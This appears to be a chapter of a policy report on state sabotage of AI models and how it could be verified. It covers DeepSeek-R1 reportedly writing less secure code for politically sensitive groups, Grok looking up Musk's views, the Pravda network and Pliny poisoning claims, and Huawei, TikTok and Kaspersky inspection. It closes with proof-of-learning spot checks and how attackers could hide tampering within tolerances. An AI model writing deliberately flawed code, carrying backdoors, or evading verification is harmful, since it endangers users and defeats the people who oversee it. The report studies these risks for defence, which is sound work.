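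Researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They then varied the system prompt, for example by telling the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Each model attempted every task five times under each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also graded, the AI grader identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

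R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms, and 27.2 percent of the time when told that it was working on an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but left out the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read the users' data. The site had severe flaws every time the test was repeated. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

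R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always carried out. When it refused, it often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, sometimes after remarking that the group was sensitive, and then gave a one-line refusal. This is good evidence of censorship in the weights. The refusals also matter for the security figures, which cover only the requests R1 accepted. *SecDrift* (2026), a later study of AI-written code, similarly advises caution about R1's figures because R1 produced code for only 43 percent of the study's prompts.

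### How solid is the result?

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking numbers. The 27.2 percent figure comes from one very specific prompt, and the company gave no comparable rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan settings.

A rough calculation supports the concern. Each prompt version produced 250 answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers and all were independent, a gap of at least 8.2 points in either direction would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. One or two of the 120 altered prompts would then look this much worse by chance. The real comparison is more precise because it used the same tasks throughout, and chance would not explain why the bad results cluster around subjects sensitive to Beijing. But judging the strength of that cluster requires the full table of rates.

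*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, reports a failed attempt to repeat the experiment. The team tested two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. They also saw none when they asked the judge yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. Gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that the team had no background in security. With only 100 answers per condition, the test had about a 30 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. An 80 percent chance would have required around 415 answers per condition. The failure is therefore weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result, which remains unconfirmed.

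*SecDrift* tested whether a nonpolitical detail in the prompt, the name of an industry, changes the security of the code a model writes. It found no consistent differences between industries, but it did find consistent differences between models. Irrelevant context therefore does not routinely make code less secure, so a political effect in R1, if real, would be more unusual.

### Sabotage or side effect

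Some readers quickly concluded that the intent was hostile. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, described the findings as part of a combined threat of adversarial influence and cyber espionage. Congressman Darin LaHood, who had proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices, took them as a sign that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Uren thought this went further than the technical evidence supported.

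CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be a form of emergent misalignment, the effect described earlier in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour much more widely. Training R1 to follow the party line may have led it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and so to write worse code when they appear in a prompt. CrowdStrike has not tested this explanation.

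Its early results fit that account fairly well. The Decoder reports a September 2025 baseline of about 23 percent flawed code, which predates the final figures. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives 42.1 percent for projects said to belong to Islamic State. R1 refused 61 percent of the requests for that group. A saboteur in Beijing would have little reason to make Islamic State the main target, but a model trained on almost any body of text would learn to associate the group with harm.

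| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | Flaws aimed at Beijing's opponents, and training examples that pair them with bad code | No such examples are public, and a very high rate was for Islamic State |
| Side effect of censorship training | Worse work on other tasks too, and a smaller effect in versions with the censorship removed | The Islamic State result fits, but nobody has published the comparison |
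| Ordinary data imbalance | The same pattern before post-training, and in other companies' models | CrowdStrike gives Western models' flaw rates only without trigger words |
| Chance or a biased judge | No effect in a larger test with human graders | One small replication found nothing |

The second and third explanations are the easiest to test. Outside groups have retrained R1 to answer questions it used to suppress. Running CrowdStrike's tasks on one of those versions would show whether the insecure code disappears along with the censorship. CrowdStrike saw the same pattern, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The behavior can therefore pass through distillation, but that would be true whether it was planted or accidental.

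Evidence can change the odds between two explanations only if one of them predicts it better:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | sabotage) / P(evidence | side effect)

Suppose an analyst initially thinks sabotage is one-tenth as likely as a side effect. Both explanations predict worse code for Tibet, so that result leaves the odds of sabotage at about one to ten. If the high rate for Islamic State is three times as likely under a side effect, the odds fall to one to thirty. More tests showing bad code for Tibet would make the analyst surer that the pattern is real, but would add little evidence about whether anyone intended it.

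The kind of flaw can help show whether it was deliberate. In the Dual_EC case, the weakness was useful only to someone who knew a secret number, which is hard to explain as an accident. R1's reported flaws, such as passwords written into the code and missing login checks, are common programming mistakes that any attacker could exploit. An intelligence service might choose such flaws because they are deniable, but the code alone cannot prove intent. An investigator would need the training examples, the instructions given to the people who wrote them, or internal tests showing that DeepSeek knew about the effect before release.

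### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of roughly 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. French government investigators traced it in 2024 to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human visitors, the researchers suggested that they might be intended for the software that collects text for AI models rather than for people.

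In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 percent of their answers. Some prompts were neutral questions, while others assumed the claim was true or imitated someone who wanted help spreading it.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often to debunk them. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects on which reliable outlets had published little. The researchers attributed this to gaps in the available information and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models. Because the two studies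 used different claims, prompts and chatbots, the difference between 33 and 5 percent is not evidence of a change over time, and each rate mainly reflects the questions asked.

Neither result establishes data poisoning. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so one that cites a Pravda page may have found it in that search rather than learned from it in training. The developer could fix the search problem by blocking the sites, but a claim learned in training would remain in the model's weights. An investigator could repeat the questions with web search switched off, and compare models trained before and after a claim first appeared. A developer could also search its training data for the network's domains and report how many pages had passed its filters.

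A Russian slant in the weights might not come from this network. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the group Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Russian-language text contains far more state media, so training on an ordinary web crawl could produce this slant. The Russian state would still have influenced the model by controlling its own press, but without targeting any AI company.

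The same CEPA article mentions an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, when asked about the atrocities in Bucha, added unprompted that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue". Chinese political training explains that remark more easily than Russian data does, and a single model may well be influenced by both.

### Text planted in code repositories

The best-known claim that someone has poisoned a major model is that Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code that later let users bypass R1's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne present this as fact, but their source is a post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, that Pliny wrote with Marco Figueroa, so the main account of the attack comes from the person who claims to have carried it out.

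Pliny could plausibly have poisoned R1 by planting text online. Pliny publishes prompts for bypassing safeguards openly, developers train on public code, and the experiments with 250 documents suggest that a small amount of planted text could be enough. But a successful bypass is poor evidence of poisoning when a model's safeguards are so easy to bypass. CAISI found that R1-0528, a later and more secure version, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common bypass technique was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. The prompt might have worked on a model that had never seen the planted text. Other people also copy such prompts around the web, so R1 could have learned them without any plan by Pliny, and a chatbot with web search might have looked them up.

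Researchers could test this fairly by running R1's weights offline and comparing Pliny's phrase with unfamiliar phrases of the same style and length, then trying Pliny's phrase on a DeepSeek model trained before the text went online. If only Pliny's phrase worked, and only on the later model, poisoning would be the best explanation. DeepSeek could check its training data for the text, but does not appear to have said anything about it. Until someone does one of these things, the case is a credible report by an interested party.

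### A model that looked up its owner's opinions

A similar problem of interpretation arose at an American company. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on topics such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

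xAI replied that nobody had told the model to do this. According to the company, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and went looking for what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison, who examined the prompt in use at the time, found no instruction to consult Musk and thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

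Grok later described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren uses this example to argue that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts. His explanation is also possible, and outsiders cannot determine the cause from the answers alone.

Users caught the first behaviour only because Grok displayed its searches. If it had learned the same deference in training and answered directly, they would have seen little more than some opinions that resembled Musk's. Observers were also willing to consider xAI's explanation, and they might not have done the same for a Chinese company. If DeepSeek had looked up Xi Jinping's speeches before answering, many people would have seen this as proof of state direction, although the model could have decided to search for them through its own reasoning, as Grok reportedly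 did.

### Has a state planted a backdoor?

No public case shows a state covertly planting a backdoor in a major AI model. CrowdStrike's result most resembles one, since particular words seem to trigger harmful behaviour, but nobody has independently confirmed it or shown that anyone intended it. The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because a competent intelligence service would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and a government that discovered a backdoor might keep it secret to study it or protect its sources.

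## What assurance did regulators get from inspecting foreign-controlled technology?

Before AI models, governments had to decide whether to trust other kinds of foreign-controlled technology, usually without proof of tampering. Britain let the Chinese company Huawei supply equipment for its telephone and broadband networks, and had specialists inspect the equipment. They found hundreds of flaws, but it took them about nine years to confirm, for more than one product, that the code they had read was the code running in the network. The United States considered inspection for the video app TikTok and for antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and rejected it both times.

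### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, agreeing a budget with the centre each year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, approved HCSEC's work programme, and GCHQ led the appointment of HCSEC's senior managers. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months.

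An Oversight Board, set up in 2014, reported on the centre every year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was the deputy chair. The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Ernst & Young found the controls against interference effective, although Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested in 2020. A contract dispute that year also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and the board objected strongly.

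The centre ended 2020 with 39 staff and had produced 30 reports. Twenty-four examined single products, five examined networks that combined several products, and one assessed software quality. The pandemic had kept many staff out of the secure building where they did their core work. In the two previous years, they had completed more evaluations with about the same number of people.

| Year | Staff at year end | Product evaluations | Network evaluations | Builds matched to their source code |
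|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 | 1 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 | 8 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 | 8 |

In 2019 this came to less than one staff-year per evaluation, which was enough to meet the NCSC's target of examining every relevant product at least once every two years. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the analysts could not have examined such large and complex products effectively without software tools that scanned all of the equipment.

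### Matching the code to the product

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler and other tools turn it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Huawei gave the centre source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If the binaries did not match the source code, the inspectors could approve clean code while the networks ran different code.

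Binary equivalence is proof that the binary Huawei released corresponds to the source code. To test for it, the centre recreates the conditions in which Huawei compiled the code, builds its own binary and compares the two. They need not be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's delivery team had been sending it only the code for features that British operators had bought, which was not enough to build the product. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it from 2017. By 2018 the centre had matched one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not use.

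Work on four pilot products showed why progress towards binary equivalence was so slow. HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) describes build machines that still contained code from earlier builds, and several copies of the same component with the same version number but different contents. Some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same source code. The board concluded that Huawei's build process made binary equivalence impractical on any useful scale, and questioned whether the programme was worth continuing.

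The inspectors had nonetheless verified eight builds by the end of 2019. The report on 2020 also gives the figure as eight, without making clear whether these were new builds. Huawei had promised to provide binary equivalence for every official release sold to British operators from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was still doing the work as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal process.

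Even a perfect match between the vendor's build and the inspectors' would not have shown whether the code was well written or secure, as the HCSEC Oversight Board stressed. It also would not have ruled out a backdoor, because if inspectors rebuild a product with the vendor's own tools, a tampered compiler could secretly insert the same backdoor into both copies.

### From assurance to limited assurance

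In its early reports, the Oversight Board told the government that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks of using Huawei's equipment. In 2018 it gave only "limited assurance", and it repeated that wording in 2019 and 2020 because Huawei had not fixed the underlying problems.

Those problems were in how Huawei wrote and maintained software. In 2018 the centre told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and memory errors that an attacker could reach from the public network. Some flaws from earlier versions remained in later ones. Many products ran on an ageing operating system in which a flaw in one program could expose everything else on the same board.

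Some of the code was also misleading. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain common functions, but in places programmers had redefined the safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one. A reviewer who read only the line that used the name would have thought the code followed the rules. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

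In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, which forced operators to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but the fix added a command that switched off the product's other protections. The centre reported many more vulnerabilities that year than the year before. The NCSC attributed the increase to better searching and some especially poor components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse. The number of flaws found therefore depends on how well inspectors search as well as on the product.

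The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not the Chinese state, had caused the defects, which many different attackers could exploit. This is credible, since flaws such as default passwords are common mistakes and would be useful to China's rivals as well as to China. But the judgement covers only the flaws the centre found, and a deliberate flaw among several hundred ordinary errors could look just like the rest. The same problem arises with the insecure code that CrowdStrike reported from DeepSeek's R1.

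Limited assurance still had practical value. The inspectors understood the equipment well enough for the NCSC to order specific repairs, and in 2019 the agency required Huawei to completely rewrite one set of code. Operators could also arrange their networks so that attackers had trouble reaching the weak parts. The NCSC saw the discovery of so many defects as evidence that the inspection model was working. It had designed the model, so it was not a neutral judge, but the Huawei executives on the board had also agreed to the reports, which were highly critical of their company.

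American sanctions then led Huawei to begin replacing American components with parts from other suppliers. Most of what the centre had learned over ten years was about equipment that would now change, and it expected to need much more work on hardware to reach the same level of confidence. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it worried that it could no longer provide enough assurance about them. The government announced at the same time that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

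### The agreement TikTok offered

US officials worried that China could use TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, to collect data on about 170 million American users and secretly change which videos they saw. TikTok's recommendation engine gathers a pool of videos that might suit a user, then uses machine-learning models to score and rank them by likely appeal. Staff can also promote particular videos, which the company calls "heating", or restrict their spread.

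ByteDance negotiated with the government throughout 2021 and 2022. The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) describes the final offer, which TikTok submitted in August 2022. A separate American subsidiary, with senior managers approved by the government, would have protected users' data and run the engine in the United States. The American software company Oracle would have hosted the platform and inspected its source code, and would have had 180 days for the first review. The government could have ordered a temporary shutdown in certain cases, such as if TikTok used code Oracle had not reviewed.

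The government rejected this proposal, but TikTok carried out parts of it anyway and said it had spent more than $2 billion on them. ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, continued to write the code.

### Two billion lines of code

The government doubted that anyone could review all of TikTok's source code. In court filings, it put the code at about two billion lines and cited an estimate from Oracle that a review would take three years. At the hearing, its lawyer said that TikTok changed the code about 1,000 times a day. In its petition, quoted by CBS News, TikTok referred to "millions of lines". The two sides may have been counting different things, and each had a reason to choose its figure, since the government wanted to show that the code was too big to inspect and TikTok wanted to show that a buyer could not rebuild it in time.

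TikTok replied that Oracle could use standard industry methods to speed up the review, and pointed to the 180-day deadline. By the government's count, meeting that deadline would have required Oracle to review about 11 million lines a day. Even the three-year estimate implies nearly two million lines a day. Both sides must therefore have expected Oracle to use software for most of the review, as the reviewers in Banbury did, and their real disagreement was about how much such a review would miss.

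The government also argued that even if Oracle could verify every line of code, China could still influence the platform through its ordinary commercial features, such as heating, in which employees promote selected videos. The same code runs whether an employee promotes a video to attract advertisers or because an official in Beijing asked for it, and it contains no backdoor or error for a reviewer to find. To tell the two cases apart, an inspector would need records of who requested each promotion and why, and some way of knowing whether the stated reasons were true.

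TikTok said that a person reviewed every video before the company promoted it, that American reviewers handled those promoted in the United States, and that its American subsidiary approved all such decisions. These controls work only if the American staff would refuse an improper request. The government predicted that the staff would comply, even if they knew that the pressure came from Beijing.

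U.S. officials acknowledged that they had no specific intelligence of China forcing TikTok to manipulate content in the United States, though they said that ByteDance had censored content in other countries at China's request. Government lawyers also argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) that China would have an incentive to exploit the app at moments of extreme importance. If so, even an honest and thorough inspection in a quiet year would provide little assurance about how the app would behave in a crisis.

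### What the courts decided

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok challenged the law in court, arguing among other things that the proposed agreement would have dealt with the danger while restricting speech less than a ban.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024. It accepted that the agreement would have reduced the risk to some extent, but it treated the dispute over Oracle's review as a matter of judgement on which courts should defer to the government, rather than a question of fact. Its ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether inspection could have worked. The judges also noted that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction.

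The court also saw a danger that inspection might give officials influence over what people said on a major communications platform, because they would supervise its daily operation and could shut it down. A forced sale would avoid that. An AI regulator that could block a model because of its political answers would raise a similar concern.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on narrower grounds. Its decision, *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), relies only on the danger to users' data and leaves open whether fear of covert manipulation could justify such a law. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of leaving that question open, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'". He also noted evidence that TikTok's software might be too large and complex for anyone to detect violations of a ban on sending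 data abroad.

### A new owner for the same algorithm

Under the law, the President had to determine that the sale would rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm. In January 2026 a deal transferred control of the US business to investors including Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake. The new joint venture said it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

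Chinese officials had earlier said that the deal would include a licence to use the algorithm. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, worried that a licence could leave the new company dependent on ByteDance. If ByteDance handed over a copy once, the new owners could change it as they liked. But if they rely on ByteDance for updates or expert help, ByteDance could still affect what Americans see, and the arrangement would look much more like the cooperation that the law forbids.

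Retraining should weaken any preferences that the ranking models learned from earlier data, especially if the joint venture trains new weights instead of adjusting ByteDance's. But it leaves the design of the system in place, including what counts as a good recommendation. In an experiment by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, image classifiers kept a backdoor built into their architecture even after complete retraining. Nobody has reported such a backdoor in TikTok, but the experiment shows why retraining on new data alone would not rule one out.

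A further dispute concerned an earlier law that had banned TikTok from government phones. The Justice Department concluded in July 2026 that the ban no longer covered the app, and the White House lifted it in August. China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) attributes the change to the app's transfer to American investors. In Techdirt's *bytedance*, Mike Masnick objects that ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent and that Americans are using the same app as before. He takes this as a sign that officials had exaggerated the danger. They may instead have cared about who could give orders to TikTok's engineers, which a sale can change without altering any code. Either way, the stated reason for lifting the ban was the change in ownership, not a test of what the algorithm recommends.

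### Kaspersky's offer

In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the country. The government had already removed the software from federal systems. Kaspersky had offered to let a trusted third party verify the security of its products, but the department replied that only a ban would be enough, because Russia had strong hacking abilities and the power to direct the company.

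Antivirus software is especially hard to prove safe by inspection. It needs deep access to a computer, and it constantly downloads new instructions about what to look for. The department feared that Kaspersky could use this access to install malicious software, or could withhold updates from chosen customers. Inspectors would have to check every update, and they could not stop the company from withholding one.

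### From readable code to weights

An AI model's weights correspond roughly to Huawei's binary, and its training data, code and random seed correspond to the source code. An inspector can't tell from a checksum on the weights whether the data and code the developer showed them produced those weights. Binary equivalence was meant to answer the same question for Huawei's software, but repeating a large training run would cost far more than repeating a software build.

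As with Huawei, a match would not show that the product was sound. If a developer trained a model on poisoned data, repeating the run exactly would produce the same poisoned model.

Having to inspect several versions of a model would also make the work harder. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the centre had to analyse each separately. New versions of AI models are easier to create, because customers fine-tune and compress them. The quantization attacks described earlier, in which harmful behaviour appeared only after compression, show that test results for one version may not hold for another.

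The main difference is that an inspector can learn less from reading a model's weights than from reading ordinary code. If a programmer writes a rule that lowers the rank of any video about Taiwan, a reviewer can, at least in principle, find it and see what it does. But when a model has learned to rank such videos lower, that tendency may be spread over millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. TikTok's engine already relied partly on learned models. Oracle could have read the code that trained and ran them, and perhaps learned that they were designed to keep users watching, but it would have had to test the models to find out how they treated videos about Taiwan.

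Testing is easier with a language model than with TikTok. Each TikTok feed depends on a user's history and on which videos are available, so two feeds can differ for many reasons other than manipulation. With a copy of an open-weight model, an inspector can run the country-swapping test described earlier while holding everything else fixed.

However, AI models are harder to repair than Huawei's code. When the British inspectors found dangerous code, the NCSC could tell Huawei which part to rewrite and then examine the new version. A developer usually cannot rewrite the part of a model that produces an opinion, but it can retrain the model. The unwanted behaviour may still persist in some form, and the inspectors would have to test the whole model again because retraining can change unrelated answers.

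The government's argument about heating applies to AI services with little change. A company that hosts a model can alter the system prompt, the filters or the choice of sources for a search, and it has ordinary reasons to do so. A host that wanted to hide certain objections to a regulation could adjust how the search tool selects comments without changing the model's weights. An inspector who had checked only the model would miss this. An agency that runs the model itself prevents the developer from changing these settings, but must then control which of its own staff and contractors can change them.

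The layout of British operators' networks also protected them by making unfixed flaws harder to exploit. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is the kind of monitor described earlier, which can block a harmful command but not a slanted summary.

The Banbury centre also partly shows how a company can pay for its own inspection without controlling it, a problem AI developers face when they admit outside evaluators. Huawei provided the money and the code, a public agency approved the programme, and separate auditors checked for interference. Even so, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that in 2019 three of the centre's reports had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators formally received them. The issues were minor, and the centre changed its software to prevent a recurrence. A similar leak from an AI evaluation could matter more if it revealed the test questions.

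## Can a training run be checked after the fact?

An inspector can check afterwards whether a developer trained a model as declared, if the developer kept detailed records and could not change them later. Repeating a small part of the run is enough to expose widespread cheating. But the inspector would need almost as much computation as the whole run took to be nearly certain that nobody altered a single step. Even then, the inspector learns only that the developer followed its declared recipe, which could include poisoned data.

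### Fixing the records in advance

Rebuilding a large AI model, as the inspectors in Banbury rebuilt Huawei's software, could mean repeating months of training, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only parts of it. They use checkpoints, which are copies of the model that a developer saves during training, along with anything else the software needs to resume. An inspector can load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one, called a segment, and compare the result with the developer's saved copy.

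This works only if the developer cannot tidy up the records after learning which segments the inspector will repeat. Hashes, the digital fingerprints described earlier, prevent that. Changing any part of a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. A developer who publishes a file's hash therefore commits to the file without revealing it. The basic scheme has four steps:

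1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, code, settings and random seed.
2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and publishes their hashes.
3. After training, a random number that nobody could have predicted selects some segments.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments. The inspector confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the training.

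The developer can publish one hash for the whole collection instead of one for every document. It hashes each document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. If someone investigates years later, the developer can prove that a particular document was in the collection by revealing a few of the intermediate hashes. If DeepSeek had published such a hash for R1's training data, it could have proved whether Pliny's text was in there.

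Small mistakes in the scheme can make it useless. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that if an inspector announces the chosen segments during training, the developer will know once the quota is used up that nobody will check the rest. Each segment must also start where the last one ended, and the final one must end at the released model. Otherwise a developer could commit to the records of an honest run and release a different model.

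### What a spot check catches

Suppose that an inspector repeats a random fraction f of a run's segments and that someone has altered m of them. If the run has many more than m segments, the chance of repeating at least one altered segment is about

1 − (1 − f)^m

| Altered segments | Chance of catching at least one by repeating 1% of the run | Share of the run to repeat for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
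| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

A spot check is therefore more useful when the attacker has to spread the tampering across more of the run. A developer might declare a clean corpus but secretly train on one with 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If each document falls in a different segment, repeating 1 percent of the run has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the developer puts them all in one segment, the chance drops to 1 percent. Putting more poisoned documents in the same batch weakens their effect slightly, but a segment can contain thousands of batches, so the developer could spread them out within it.

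Nguyen and colleagues tested spot checks on networks with up to 500,000 weights. They simulated developers who skipped the end of training and filled in the missing records from earlier ones. The inspector repeated ten segments of 50 steps each. This caught every developer who skipped half of the run, but missed 31 to 49 percent of those who skipped a tenth, depending on the type of network. The predicted maximum was 35 percent. Repeating 29 segments should catch 95 percent of developers who skip a tenth. But if a developer had tampered with just one segment to plant a backdoor, repeating ten segments would have had only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of catching it.

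An inspector can do somewhat better than choosing segments at random. Neighbouring checkpoints can be compared without rerunning any training, and a sudden large change should stand out. An intruder who replaced the whole file would probably cause such a change. It would also make sense to always repeat the last few segments, because an attacker has a reason to plant a backdoor late, when less clean training follows that could weaken it.

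### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) set out an early version of this scheme. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the updates. The scheme was meant to let trainers prove that they had done the work of training a model, so a forgery counts as a success only if it takes less computation than honest training. That is the wrong test for sabotage, because a foreign intelligence service might be willing to pay for a second training run.

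The scheme did not hold up well even by its own standard. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes ways to forge the logs, and Nguyen and colleagues cite it as evidence that forging can take less computation than training. In one type of forgery that is especially relevant to tampering, the log ends at the right weights and passes the check but includes at least one update that honest training could not have produced.

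In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which mainly checks whether the developer used the data it declared. As Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OVIG*, the method relies on the tendency of models to overfit examples they have seen recently. If a checkpoint does no better than usual on the batch it was supposedly just trained on, the developer may not have used that batch. The inspector can measure this by running the model on the data, without repeating any training. The method is good at finding missing data, but a small additional influence on training might leave the expected overfitting intact and so go unnoticed.

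Su and colleagues tried to exploit this. They picked 100 predictions on which a Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored the right answer only slightly higher than the runner-up. During 100 steps of training, they added a push towards the runner-up to each update. This changed 86 of the 100 predictions, both when nobody was checking and when the attacker had to pass a check based on proof-of-training-data. However, they used a simplified version that checked ten steps at a time, so the full protocol might do better.

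Ordinary tests would not have revealed this kind of manipulation either. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, Su and colleagues changed all ten of their target predictions, but the model's overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Why honest runs disagree

A proof-of-learning verifier cannot reject every mismatch, because honestly repeating the same computation can give a slightly different result. One cause is rounding, which the compiler attack also exploited. The rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of processing units, and different chips split it differently. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so these differences carry over into later steps.

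Inspectors usually deal with this by setting a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs at ten times the largest error they saw when repeating their own honest run. For one type of image network, the tolerance was sometimes as large as 84 percent of the distance the weights had moved during the segment. One dishonest run passed the check despite skipping the last 15 of a segment's 50 steps.

Su and colleagues measured how much tampering a tolerance can hide. They first repeated the same honest training on ten types of GPU to see how much the results varied. They then limited the attacker to pushes that were each small enough to pass the check. The table shows how often the attacker changed the target predictions when the check measured only the total distance between the developer's weights and the inspector's.

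| Steps between checkpoints | BERT (text classifier) | Qwen3 (language model) | ResNet (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer segments need fewer checkpoints, but rounding differences build up over each segment. The tolerance therefore has to be larger, which lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

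Su and colleagues propose OVIG, a method that compares gradients instead. A gradient lists how much the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly. OVIG uses the whole spread of differences between the developer's gradient and the inspector's, because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. Against this check, the attack failed every time, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. OVIG also detected cruder deviations, such as skipping a tenth of a batch or changing one word or word-piece in the input.

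The tolerance still leaves an attacker a little room. In the Qwen experiment, the attacker could typically move a prediction about one seventy-thousandth of the way to the runner-up in 100 steps. If these changes added up steadily, a million steps would move it about a seventh of the way. Su and colleagues did not test this, and they chose predictions that were unusually easy to change. For most purposes, the greater danger is a large change in a segment that nobody repeats.

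OVIG can also reject honest work. It did so for at most 0.5 percent of segments in the main tests, but for 1.1 percent when Su and colleagues set the tolerance on one dataset and used it on another. At that rate, an inspector who repeated 25 segments would have about a one in four chance of wrongly rejecting at least one, if the errors were independent. A rejection would therefore need further checking before it could support an accusation of sabotage.

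### Getting exactly the same numbers

If honest runs always gave identical results, the inspector could set the tolerance to zero and treat any mismatch as a departure from the declared run. Honest runs vary partly because of software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that different physical cards of the same GPU model give identical outputs, so manufacturing differences don't cause the variation. One cause is that groups of calculations add their results to the same total in an unpredictable order, but software can force a fixed order.

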